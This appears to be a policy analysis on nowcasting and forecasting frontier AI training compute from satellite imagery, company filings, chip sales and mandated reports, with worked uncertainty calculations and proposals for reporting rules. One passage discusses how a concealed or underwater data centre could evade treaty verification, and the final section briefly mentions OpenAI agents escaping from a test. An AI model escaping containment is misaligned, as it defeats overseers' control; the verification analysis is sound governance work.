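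Thermal cameras on drones can help show whether a site is running. The drones have to fly nearby, though, and a foreign government can refuse them access to its airspace. Thermal images from ordinary satellites are much coarser, with pixels about 100 metres across on Landsat-8.

Epoch estimated in November 2026 that its database covered 45% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% interval of 30% to 78%. The database's total also grows when Epoch finds an older site it had missed, so forecasters should measure growth across a fixed set of sites or use construction dates.

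### From cooling equipment to a training run

Colossus 2 belongs to SpaceX's AI business, formerly xAI. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* puts its IT power at 946 MW from mid-June 2026. The cooling equipment could support about 850 MW and the turbines about 900 MW.

The 946 MW itself comes from the company. SpaceX's share-sale filing, its Form S-1, lists clusters with about 210 MW, 220 MW and more than 400 MW of "compute power". Epoch takes this to mean the power of the AI servers and adds 14% for other IT equipment:

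(210 + 220 + 400) × 1.14 = 946 MW

The cooling estimate is 10% lower than SpaceX's figure, well within the model's usual error. It therefore supports that figure, but is too imprecise to show whether the true value was 850 or 950 MW.

The next step is to count the chips. The filing lists about 110,000 Nvidia GB200 processors and at least 330,000 GB300s, or 440,000 in total. Nvidia also uses "GB200" for a unit containing two processors, so if the filing counts units, the total could be 880,000 processors. But 830 MW would then provide only 0.94 kW per processor, less than the chip alone draws at full load, without counting the rest of the server. Epoch's count of 440,000 is therefore the plausible one.

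Each chip can perform about 5 × 10^15 8-bit operations a second, so the site's peak speed is 2.2 × 10^21. This equals 1.1 million H100-equivalents, a unit that expresses computing speed as a number of Nvidia H100 chips. In 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, at 40% of peak speed, the site could perform

2.2 × 10^21 × 8.64 × 10^6 × 0.4 = 7.6 × 10^27 FLOP

| Assumption | Effect if it is wrong |
|---|---|
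| The chip count is right to within 10% | Changes the result by a factor of up to 1.1 |
| The chips run at 40% of peak, with a plausible range of 30–50% | Changes it by a factor of up to 1.3 |
| Training uses 8-bit arithmetic | Halves it if training uses 16-bit arithmetic |
| One run uses the whole site | Halves it if the run gets half the chips |
| The run lasts 100 days | Raises it to 1.1 × 10^28 for 150 days |
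| The run uses no other site | Raises it if the developer links several sites |

Together, the first two errors give a 90% interval of about 5.8 × 10^27 to 1.0 × 10^28. The other rows are scenario choices, which a forecaster should state separately. The physical limit, with every chip running at full speed for 100 days, would be 1.9 × 10^28.

Without the S-1, the estimate would start from 850 MW of cooling and a guess about the chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), by Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart, puts the power draw of 100,000 H100s at about 130 MW. At that rate, the chips in Colossus 2 would give about 1.5 times as much speed per watt as H100s. Errors of a factor of 1.5 for power, 1.5 for chip type and 1.3 for utilisation combine to a factor of about 1.9, because independent errors partly cancel. The estimate would be 6.8 × 10^27, with an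 interval of 3.6 × 10^27 to 1.3 × 10^28. The company's filing narrows the error from a factor of 1.9 to 1.3, but an outsider could have got the order of magnitude without it.

The central result is about 15 times the estimated training compute of Grok 4, but it doesn't show that anyone has done a training run that large. Epoch lists Anthropic and the programming-tool company Cursor as users of Colossus 2 alongside SpaceX, and the fans look the same whether the chips are training a model or answering customers. Even if a run used the whole site, its size wouldn't show how good the resulting model was.

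The ceiling is more useful for checking growth. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for computing capacity at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or 3.3-fold a year. Training runs are also getting 1.4 times longer each year, so the compute used in a run at a single site could grow 4.6-fold a year, close to the fivefold trend in training compute. A forecast of much faster growth needs an explanation, such as training runs spread across several sites.

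### Chips, customs and accounts

Chip sales can be used to set an upper limit on a company's total computing, including runs spread over several sites. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), of the Existential Risk Observatory, use Epoch's data on 20.2 million AI chips. Epoch traced 15.7 million of them to an owning company. Of the rest, it attributed about 1.1 million to China and 3.4 million to a mix of smaller and unknown owners. Epoch assumes that chips come into use one quarter after they are sold.

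The supply of parts limits how much a manufacturer can produce, even if it hides its output. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, which few firms make. Epoch AI estimates that in 2028 Nvidia will have 11 times as much usable memory as Huawei and get 9 times as much computing from each gigabyte, which puts Huawei's output at about 1% of Nvidia's. If Huawei also smuggled in ten times its domestic supply, its output would still be about 11% of Nvidia's, so even a large error in the smuggling estimate wouldn't change which company is ahead.

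Customs statistics usually come out a month or two after the goods cross the border. They give value and quantity by category, but a category may combine AI servers with ordinary ones, and chips can pass through third countries. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) points out that smuggled chips may leave no formal record. Government purchasing documents can fill some of the gap. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit networks, found references to American and Taiwanese technology in documents about data-centre projects in Xinjiang. Such references can show which technology a project involves, but rarely the total number of chips.

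Analysts can use a company's accounts to estimate the most it can build. Epoch's cost model assumes $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, including $26 billion for servers and networking, so a company that spends $19 billion can add about half a gigawatt. This calculation leaves out rented capacity, and payments can come long before or after a site opens. Listed American companies publish accounts roughly six weeks after each quarter. Private companies may publish nothing until they sell shares or bonds, although the documents for a large loan sometimes name the site and its completion date.

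### What people can reveal

Job postings appear immediately and can reveal a location or a new line of work. An analyst who sees an advertisement for data-centre technicians in a small town can look for the site in satellite images. But postings are not a sound basis for estimating power capacity in megawatts, because firms advertise jobs they don't fill and contractors hire many of the staff.

Whistleblowers can report what no image shows, such as which model a site trained and how well it did. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a proposal by Scher and colleagues, notes that data centres depend on many people, from AI researchers to air-conditioning technicians. If each of N people independently has a chance p of speaking out in a given year, the chance that at least one does is

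1 − (1 − p)^N

If each person independently had a 0.1% chance of speaking out, an invented figure, the chance that at least one would do so is 63% for a project with 1,000 people but only 10% for one with 100. In practice, people share fears and loyalties, so their decisions aren't independent and the true chance for a large project could be much lower. An employee who speaks out may also know only part of the project, and forecasters can't plan around when that will happen.

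A state can also use spies, intercepted communications and hacking. These methods could reveal the size and purpose of a training run, but outsiders rarely learn how accurate the findings are. US law limits what intelligence agencies can collect on American companies and citizens, so for the United States, secret collection is mainly useful for monitoring developers abroad. *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an article in a CIA journal, argues that AI will make technical collection cheap but fill the information environment with noise, making human sources more important.

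The table compares the methods. Where nobody has published an error, it gives a rough judgement.

| Method | What it bounds | Typical error | Delay | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | IT power | Factor of 1.5 | Days for an image; two or three months for an estimate | Hidden or unfamiliar cooling |
| Thermal images | Whether a site is running | Poor guide to exact power | Days | Airspace access; coarse satellite images |
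| Permits and utility records | Planned power | Tens of per cent, more if plans change | Often months ahead of operation | Few online outside the US |
| Chip sales | A company's total computing | Factor of 1.5 to 2 | About a quarter | Unknown owners |
| Customs records | A country's imports | Factor of 2 or more | One or two months | Broad categories and smuggling |
| Accounts and debt filings | Spending | A few per cent for dollars; factor of 1.5 for power | About six weeks after the quarter | Private firms and rented capacity |
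| Job postings | Location and type of work | No usable number | None | Contractors and unfilled posts |
| Whistleblowers | Purpose, compute or test results | Varies with the person's access | Unpredictable | Retaliation; hard to confirm |
| Secret collection | Potentially any of these | Not public | Not public | Law and secrecy |

### Developers abroad and claims at home

These methods are most valuable for developers whose reports a forecaster cannot get. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* covers a campus in Inner Mongolia with an estimated 170 MW of IT power and 81,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch's evidence that buildings were running included water vapour above the cooling towers and the coloured streaks that moving fans leave on satellite images. For a building that was not yet running, Epoch added three months to the date of a local government filing to allow for installing servers. It also assumed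 that chips filled about 76% of the available space, the reported average for the area, so an unusually full building would have more computing power than Epoch estimated.

In 100 days at 40% of peak speed, Horinger could perform 5.5 × 10^26 operations, about as many as Epoch estimates for Grok 4. That maximum would halve if the chips had to train in 16-bit arithmetic. Epoch updated the page on 6 November using images no newer than 20 August, so the observations were at least 11 weeks old.

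Images of a data center don't show how its chips will be used, as another project in Inner Mongolia illustrates. TechNode (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Huawei Ascend 950DT chips there. Epoch's figures for the same chip at Horinger imply that 160,000 of them are equivalent to about 78,000 H100s. The report's sources said that DeepSeek currently plans to use the chips only to run models for customers. A forecaster who saw only the building wouldn't know this and might add all of them to China's training capacity. Outsiders can't confirm the plan, and DeepSeek could change it.

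The same methods can check a domestic developer's claims. 3DTested's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity* reports that Musk announced the site had reached 1 GW when Epoch could see only about 350 MW of cooling. Even a twofold error in the cooling model would not have closed that gap. Epoch later estimated that the site reached 946 MW in June 2026, so the announcement was premature rather than invented. The Federation of American Scientists also found that company announcements didn't match satellite images at the first Colossus site and at a data centre in the United Arab Emirates.

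A forecaster inside government can use the same check on mandated reports, though imagery exposes exaggeration well and understatement poorly. If a developer reported a training run of 2 × 10^28 FLOP in 100 days at Colossus 2 alone, the figure would exceed the strict physical limit. A report of 10^26 FLOP would pass the check even if the true figure were ten times higher.

### How large a site could be hidden

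Large data centres are hard to hide because of their cooling equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a classifier that searched satellite images and found every data centre above 10 MW in its sample, but missed all four smaller ones. Four misses are weak evidence, since a classifier that normally found 40% of small sites would still miss all four 13% of the time. But the pattern also has a physical explanation. A 10 MW site often needs cooling towers, which only 3% of American commercial buildings up to 18,500 square metres have. A 1 MW site can use the kind of chillers found on hospitals and hotels.

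The table combines their assessment of sites that nobody is trying to conceal with the same 100-day calculation.

| Size in H100-equivalents | Approximate power | Can outsiders find it? | Training compute in 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Very unlikely; it fits in a 12-metre container | 6.8 × 10^23 |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Difficult | 6.8 × 10^24 |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Usually | 6.8 × 10^25 |
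| 100,000 | 100 MW or more | Very likely | 6.8 × 10^26 |

Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out a concealed site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. 10,000 would be enough for a training run above the European trigger of 10^25 FLOP, and 100,000 for one well above the American trigger of 10^26 FLOP. A researcher at MIRI guessed that between 10,000 and 500,000 H100-equivalents would escape monitoring under an international agreement to halt the most advanced AI development. If someone could use all 500,000 together, they could carry out a run of 3.4 × 10^27 FLOP.

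Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, examined hiding 100,000 H100-equivalents underwater. They calculated that even a modest current of 0.17 metres a second would keep the rise in surface temperature within natural variation, so thermal satellites probably wouldn't find the site. A listening device would have to be within roughly 5 to 20 kilometres to detect it. Construction would be easier to spot, because only 20 to 30 ships in the world could lay the power cable.

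Keeping such a cluster running would be harder than cooling it. When Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,384 chips, training was unexpectedly interrupted about every three hours. At the same rate per chip, a cluster of 100,000 would be interrupted about every half hour, and many repairs need someone to handle the equipment. Teague and colleagues conclude that a state would find it easier to hide a data centre underground or in an ordinary industrial building.

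Power records are of limited help in identifying large AI data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 MW worldwide, and factories and cryptocurrency mines also draw constant power. Scher and Thiergart add that military reactors can produce up to the low hundreds of megawatts, so a state might power a large site without using the grid.

Researchers are more optimistic about agreements that give inspectors access. Oxford Martin School's *Verification for International AI Governance* concludes that states could verify rules on AI work in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. Verification would need special hardware at each site, but inspectors can only install it at sites they know about. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) warns that splitting training among many small clusters would also defeat methods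 that look for one large building. States may refuse access for reasons unrelated to AI, since monitoring can expose military weaknesses. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) describes this as a trade-off between transparency and security.

### Counting Soviet missiles

American estimates of Soviet intercontinental missiles show how much direct observation can help, and how overconfident analysts can remain afterwards. In June 1961, the National Intelligence Estimate, a joint assessment by the intelligence agencies, put the number of operational Soviet launchers at 50 to 100. The Air Force thought there were more, while the Army and Navy thought there were only a few. Analysts had little direct evidence and relied partly on judgements about what the Soviet Union could build and would want.

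Corona reconnaissance satellites then photographed many of the suspected sites, and in September the agencies cut the estimate to 10 to 25. Later evidence put the true number at about four. The June range was 12 to 25 times the true number, and the September range was still 2.5 to 6 times the true number.

Three months of images had removed most of the error, so a forecaster should prefer a count of installed equipment to an inference from announcements or industrial capacity. But the September range extended only a factor of 1.6 above and below its middle value, and the true number was a quarter of that value. An interval for an unfamiliar foreign programme should therefore be wider than measurement error alone would require.

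Analysts can also count hardware correctly and still draw the wrong conclusion from the count. In 1976 the CIA raised its estimate of the share of Soviet output going to defence from 6–8% to 11–13%, although its picture of Soviet forces had barely changed. It raised the estimate mainly because it had overestimated how efficiently Soviet industry made weapons. Similarly, a forecaster with an accurate count of AI chips must still estimate how efficiently the developer turns computing into capability.

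### Build the capacity or buy it

Governments could do this work themselves or pay outside groups for it. One reason to pay outside groups is that much of the evidence is already public. Stanford HAI's *Re-Imagining Espionage in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* argues that intelligence agencies now have too much data rather than too little, and that a lot of it comes from open sources. Epoch's database covered 86 sites in September 2026, with published methods that others can check. Images are also cheap. Using invented figures of five square kilometres per site on average and $100 per square kilometre, monthly images of all 86 sites would cost about $520,000 a year. Another advantage is that allies, legislators and the developer itself can challenge an unclassified estimate.

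The case for a government building its own analysis capacity is that outside groups have no power to demand records or collect secrets, and may depend on companies for money or access. A government's requests to a contractor could also reveal which sites worry it. And an agency without its own analysts can't tell whether the estimates it buys are any good. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* gives an outside estimate and includes the hope that the US government secretly has a credible one of its own, which shows how little outsiders know about its current capacity.

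Agencies should buy the images and first estimates from a supplier, because duplicating them would add little. They should build a small team to combine those estimates with secret information and check the supplier's work. Each year, the team could estimate ten randomly chosen sites before seeing the supplier's figures. If the two estimates for a site differed by more than a factor of 1.5, the team could look for the cause and use a visit or the operator's records to determine which was right.

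## Combine the sources into one forecast

A forecaster with a developer's report, an estimate from satellite images and an entry in a public database may have three different answers to the same question. The following procedure combines them into one forecast.

1. Name the quantity and the date. "The training compute of the largest run that any developer has finished by 1 January 2029" can turn out right or wrong, whereas "AI progress by 2029" can't.
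2. Convert every source to that definition. Epoch AI, for example, records the compute of a separate fine-tuning phase in its own column, so its main figure can leave out work that a regulator's total includes.
3. Correct known bias, using cases where a developer and an outsider measured the same thing.
4. Age each figure to today by multiplying it by the growth expected since, and widen its interval because that growth is uncertain.
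5. Weight the sources by precision, so that a source with half the typical error gets four times the weight.
6. Project the result forward, widening the interval with each year.
7. Write down which observations would change the forecast, and by how much.

Matching definitions comes before correcting bias because a difference in definitions can look like bias. The third step can also make the forecast worse. In one application in *Corrected Forecast Combinations* (2026), correcting each forecast before averaging gave a mean squared error 21% higher than plain averaging, probably because each correction had to be estimated separately. With only two or three overlapping cases, it is safer to leave the central figure unchanged and widen the interval.

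### A worked example

All the figures in this example are illustrative. An analyst at a regulator wants to know the training compute of the largest run finished so far, counting pre-training and reinforcement learning. Three current sources are available:

- A mandated report gives 2.4 × 10^27 FLOP, of which 0.4 × 10^27 went to generating synthetic data. The analyst's definition leaves that out, so the figure becomes 2.0 × 10^27.
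- Satellite images show a site that could have performed 6 × 10^27 operations in the time available. The analyst assumes that half of this went to the run, which gives 3.0 × 10^27.
- An estimate from public data gives 1.0 × 10^27.

Errors in compute multiply, so the analyst works with base-10 logarithms. If a 90% interval extends by a factor f in both directions, the standard deviation is

σ = log10(f) / 1.645

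Each source's weight is proportional to 1/σ², and the combined estimate has a standard deviation of

σ now = 1 / √(sum of 1/σ²)

| Source | log10 of estimate | 90% interval | σ | 1/σ² | Weight with the report | Weight without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandated report | 27.30 | 1.5x | 0.107 | 87.3 | 86% | none |
| Imagery | 27.48 | 3x | 0.29 | 11.9 | 12% | 81% |
| Public data | 27.00 | 10x | 0.61 | 2.7 | 3% | 19% |

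With the report, the weighted average is 27.31, or 2.1 × 10^27 FLOP. The sum of 1/σ² is 101.9, so σ is 0.099. The 90% interval is 1.4 to 3.0 × 10^27, a factor of about 1.5 in each direction. Without the report, the average is 27.39, or 2.4 × 10^27, and the interval is 0.9 to 6.6 × 10^27, a factor of 2.7 in each direction.

The nowcast therefore depends mostly on the report. In practice, only someone with access to confidential files, such as an official at the EU's AI Office, could use the report, so everyone else has to use the last column.

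To project forward, the analyst assumes fivefold growth a year, which is 0.7 on the log scale, with a standard deviation of 0.2 a year. After h years, the standard deviation of the forecast is

σ ahead = √(σ now² + (0.2 × h)²)

A standard deviation of 0.2 means the analyst expects yearly growth between 2.3-fold and 10.7-fold. This range is much wider than Epoch's interval of fourfold to sixfold because Epoch's interval describes average past growth, and growth over the next two years may differ from that average.

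With the report, the central forecast for two years ahead is 5.1 × 10^28 FLOP, with an interval from 1.1 × 10^28 to 2.5 × 10^29, a factor of 4.8 either way. Without the report, it is 6.1 × 10^28 FLOP, with an interval of a factor of 6.1 either way.

### What a report is worth at each horizon

The table shows how far the 90% interval extends in each direction. The last column is for an analyst who has only a six-month-old report and projects its figures forward to today.

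| Years ahead | All three sources, fresh | Imagery and public data, fresh | Six-month-old report alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5x | 2.7x | 1.7x |
| 1 | 2.3x | 3.5x | 3.3x |
| 2 | 4.8x | 6.1x | 6.9x |
| 3 | 10.0x | 11.9x | 14.6x |

The report nearly halves the interval's factor for today but cuts it by only about a fifth two years ahead, because by then uncertainty about growth causes almost all of the error. Even a report with no error would leave a factor of about 4.5 at two years.

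The six-month-old report gives a better nowcast than the fresh independent estimates, but it loses this advantage at a horizon of about 1.2 years. A two-year forecast from the report has to extrapolate across two and a half years, and the extra half-year adds more error than the report's precision removes.

An analyst who has the old report and the fresh estimates should use both, with weights that depend on the horizon. For a nowcast, the best weight for the aged report is 76%, which gives an interval of 1.6x. For a two-year forecast, the best weight is only 32%, and the interval is 5.9x. The report gets less weight in the longer forecast because the analyst uses the same growth rate to age it and to project forward. If true growth is faster than assumed, the aged report is already too low today, and the projection then falls further behind.

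These results depend heavily on the growth uncertainty. If the analyst halves it to 0.1 a year, the two-year intervals shrink to 2.3x with the fresh report and 3.5x without it, and the old report alone gives 2.8x. The crossover moves from 1.2 years to about 5.5 years. It disappears if growth varies independently from year to year, because errors then partly cancel over time. The report's precision matters less. If it were accurate only to within a factor of two, the nowcast would widen from 1.5x to 1.8x and the two-year forecast from 4.8x to 5.0x.

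A single report mostly improves the nowcast, but a series of reports also improves the forecast because it measures growth. Suppose growth is uncertain but constant, and the same three sources arrive again a year later with new, independent errors. The forecast interval for two years after that second set narrows from 4.8x to 3.1x. If the analyst has only imagery and public data in both years, the interval stays at about 6.1x, because estimates that are off by a factor of 2.7 can hardly measure one year's growth.

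In the last step of the procedure, the analyst can use the same calculation to write down today that next year's nowcast should be about 1.0 × 10^28 FLOP, and that if it is only 4.1 × 10^27, the growth estimate will fall from fivefold to about 2.7-fold. Committing to the size of the revision in advance makes it harder to explain away an unexpected figure.

### What breaks the arithmetic

The formula for the weights assumes that the sources' errors are independent, but in AI they often aren't. Epoch's estimate for GPT-4 relies on second-hand reporting, so a news article with the same leaked figures adds no new evidence. Epoch's power figure for Colossus 2 comes from SpaceX's share filing, so only the estimate from cooling equipment could independently confirm a mandated report that used the same chip count.

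If n sources each have a standard deviation of σ and every pair has a correlation of ρ, their average has a standard deviation of

σ × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

Combining two independent estimates, each accurate to within a factor of 3, gives an estimate accurate to within a factor of 2.2. If their errors have a correlation of 0.8, the combined estimate is accurate only to within a factor of 2.8, and adding more estimates with the same correlation would not reduce that below about 2.7.

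*When Does Combining Software-Effort Estimates Help?* (2026) points out that weights based only on each source's own error don't account for what the sources share. A forecaster can in principle include the correlations, but the results are often strange. In the worked example, if the correlation between the imagery and the public data rose above 0.48, the best weight for the public data would be negative. A forecaster would need very good evidence about the errors to justify subtracting a source. *Downside-Controlled Online Forecast Combination under Delayed and Revised Outcomes* (2026) shows that highly correlated sources make the estimated weights unstable, and that restricting the weights to between 0 and 1 adds a small bias but removes much of the instability. When two sources rely on the same statement, the simplest solution is to drop the less precise one.

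Economists usually estimate weights from each source's past errors. *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of more than 50 years of research, traces the method to a 1969 paper by Bates and Granger, who suggested ignoring the correlations between those errors because they are hard to estimate. People forecasting AI have even less evidence about past errors, because developers may never publish the true compute of a closed model. The intervals in the worked example are therefore judgements, and a forecaster should try a few alternatives before relying on any result.

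Combining the sources doesn't remove a bias they share, either. Suppose the developer split the largest run across two sites and all three sources missed half of it because they covered only one site. The combined estimate would be too low by a factor of two but still have a 90% interval of 1.5x, which would contain the truth only about 8% of the time.

Disagreement between sources can reveal a bias, provided they don't share it. In the example, the report and the imagery differ by 0.18 on the log scale, well within the 0.31 that their errors would typically produce. If they differed by a factor of ten, the gap would be more than three standard deviations, and chance would produce one that large only about once in 800 cases. The forecaster should then look for the mistake instead of averaging, because neither source would support the average. The developer may have rented computing elsewhere,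 or the analyst may have assumed the wrong number format.

The projection also assumes that the trend continues, and a change in training methods, such as OpenAI's shift to post-training with GPT-5, can end it. If growth in the largest run fell from fivefold to twofold a year, the true figure after two years would be 6.3 times lower than the central forecast, outside the 4.8x interval. Forecasters can account for this better by adding a separate scenario, such as a 20% chance that growth falls to twofold, than by widening a single bell curve.

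### Which source for which question

The worked example concerns compute, but a forecaster may be asked about something that compute hardly constrains. Capability depends as much on algorithmic efficiency as on the size of the training run, and the uncertainty about efficiency is larger than the uncertainty about compute that a mandated report could remove.

| Question | Best source | Main weakness |
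|---|---|---|
| How large is the largest training run? | For officials, the developer's technical documentation; for others, site capacity from imagery and company filings | Officials must request the documentation; capacity is a ceiling and doesn't show what a developer ran |
| How capable are the best models? | Outside tests that keep the same harness and scoring rules | Tests become too easy, and outsiders rarely see unreleased models |
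| How much AI research does AI do? | The developer's work records, examined by an evaluator inside the company | So far one firm, with heavy redactions and no agreed measure |
| How far apart are countries? | Chip supply for compute; tests of downloadable models for capability | Chips may serve customers instead of training models, and a country's best models may be closed |
| How often do serious incidents happen? | Mandated incident reports | Narrow definitions, late discovery and yearly publication |

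Mandated reports come first only for incidents and, for officials, the largest run.

Forecasters can estimate AI's share of AI research better from several weak measures than from one. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 metrics and argues that they are most useful in combination. They include how researchers spend their time, how many researchers a firm employs, how it divides its compute, and the capital share of research spending, which rises if a firm spends more on computing relative to staff. If AI were taking over research, the capital share should rise and researchers should spend less time writing code. If a company's automation index rose without either of these changes, a forecaster should doubt the index. Chan and colleagues think outsiders can already estimate headcount and the division of compute from public sources.

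### Changes to the rules that would help most

California may soon change its AI rules. In November 2026 the state's Government Operations Agency recommended mandatory standards, independent testing throughout training, and wider incident reporting, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* adds that developers would have to disclose how much computing they use to automate AI development. The recommendations are not binding, but legislators can introduce bills from 7 December.

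For forecasts a year or more ahead, the most valuable addition would be developers' planned training runs. If every leading developer told a regulator how much compute its largest run in the coming year would use, and these plans were accurate to within a factor of two, a two-year forecast would need only one year of extrapolation and its interval would shrink from 4.8x to 2.8x. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) includes current and upcoming runs in what developers should report to government. California's recommendations, as the governor's office summarises them, contain no such duty.

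Next, the reports need common definitions, because a series of reports is useful only if they all count the same things. In *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) propose that developers count everything they spend on a project, including teacher models and abandoned versions, and file an itemised report that auditors can check. They object to guidelines from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, because those guidelines would count only end-to-end training and leave out discarded branches.

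For forecasting, the itemised list matters more than how that dispute is resolved, because a forecaster can calculate either total from separate lines for pre-training, reinforcement learning, synthetic data, teacher models and abandoned versions. Casper and colleagues would also let developers exclude work that only reduces risks to society, so that a compute threshold doesn't discourage safety work. That makes sense for a legal threshold, but the report should still list this work on its own line. Otherwise, a firm could change its total by reclassifying a project.

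Changing California's definitions would be slow, because only the legislature can do it. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, earlier drafts would have let the Attorney General change them by regulation. New York's office could act sooner by asking developers to itemise their compute on its disclosure form.

Auditing a sample of developers' reports would show how far to trust the rest. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that the law has no systematic way to check compliance, so enforcement depends on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. Suppose developers file 40 reports a year and four contain a serious error. An auditor who checked ten at random would have a 70% chance of finding at least one of the four.

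The audits would also supply the overlapping cases that bias correction needs. With ten audited figures, the corrected interval is only about 17% wider on the log scale than if the forecaster knew the true bias and spread, but with two it is almost five times as wide. This works only if someone other than the developer picks the sample, since audits of reports the developer selects would reveal little about the rest.

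In September, California Governor Newsom signed laws that set standards for independent verification organisations and create a registry of auditors. But evaluators sign contracts with the companies they evaluate, as Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan points out in Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). Rif Saurous of METR told a state Senate hearing that auditors face "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the labs. Under the November recommendations, the state could assign auditors instead, which would weaken that pressure. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* reports that verifiers would also give regulators their unredacted findings. Officials would then see the kind of evidence that Anthropic removed from METR's report, though the public still might not.

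Outside forecasters would gain most if governments published aggregates promptly. Chan and colleagues recommend that governments collect figures such as the division of compute and the capital share in confidence, possibly as industry-wide totals. Under the worked example's assumptions, a published figure accurate to within a factor of 1.5 gives a nowcast accurate to within a factor of 1.7 if the figure is six months old and 2.4 if it is a year old. After about 14 months, the nowcast is less accurate than the independent estimates. An agency that waits a year to protect competitors therefore loses most of the figure's value for nowcasting, although the growth rate remains useful.

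Faster incident reports would add much less to the forecast. The November recommendations would shorten California's deadline from 15 days to 48 hours, but something that grows fivefold a year grows only about 6% in those 13 days. The shorter deadline could still matter a great deal to officials who have to respond. A forecaster would gain more from quarterly totals that show when each incident happened and when it was discovered.

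The recommendations that propose disclosing compute used for automated research would also let the state cap the use of AI to build better AI. If a cap depended on the disclosed figure, developers would have a reason to classify less of their computing as automated research, and the reported amount could level off just when the activity was growing fastest. Auditors should therefore check this figure first.

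### Trade secrets, security and cost

One reason for developers to resist is that competitors could learn from their planned compute and dates. Anthropic gave a similar reason for redacting METR's report. This objection is weaker against confidential reporting than against publication, so Kolt and colleagues would send commercially sensitive details of development only to government. Participating developers would receive safety information from each other, but not these details.

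Rounding the reported figures would also help. If developers reported planned compute only in bands that each span a factor of two, the interval for the two-year forecast would widen only slightly, from 2.8x to 2.9x. The regulator doesn't need the architecture, data or training method to make that forecast, so a rule aimed at forecasting could leave them out.

Confidential reporting makes the security objection more serious. A file with the size, date and location of every leading developer's next training run would be a target for foreign spies and rivals, and one leak would reveal all of their plans. Kolt and colleagues list strong information security as the first requirement for any agency that receives such reports, and acknowledge that governments will need time and talent to build it. An agency could reduce the damage from a leak by collecting ranges instead of exact figures and storing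 cluster locations separately.

Compute reporting should cost the largest firms little. Suppose four employees, who each cost $500,000 a year, spent three months on an itemised report. These figures are invented but generous, and they put the cost of the report at $500,000. That is about 0.4% of the $140 million rental cost of a run of 10^26 operations, but 3.6% of the cost of a run of 10^25.

Audits cost more, and they may require computing power as well as staff. AI Central's *Safety or Smoke and Mirrors?*, an opinion newsletter, argues that the leading labs can absorb such costs more easily than smaller developers can, so new rules may protect them from competition. OpenAI opposed California's earlier attempts at regulation, but Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that in August 2026 it asked for stronger rules, including monitoring of models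 during training and evaluation. Protection from competition might partly explain the reversal, but OpenAI had also just had agents escape from a test, which is enough reason to ask for stronger rules.

A regulator could limit the burden by requiring every firm above the trigger to itemise its compute but auditing smaller firms less often. States could also agree on one form. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) calls harmonisation between jurisdictions critical to reducing compliance costs. A single form would also give forecasters figures they could compare across states without conversion.
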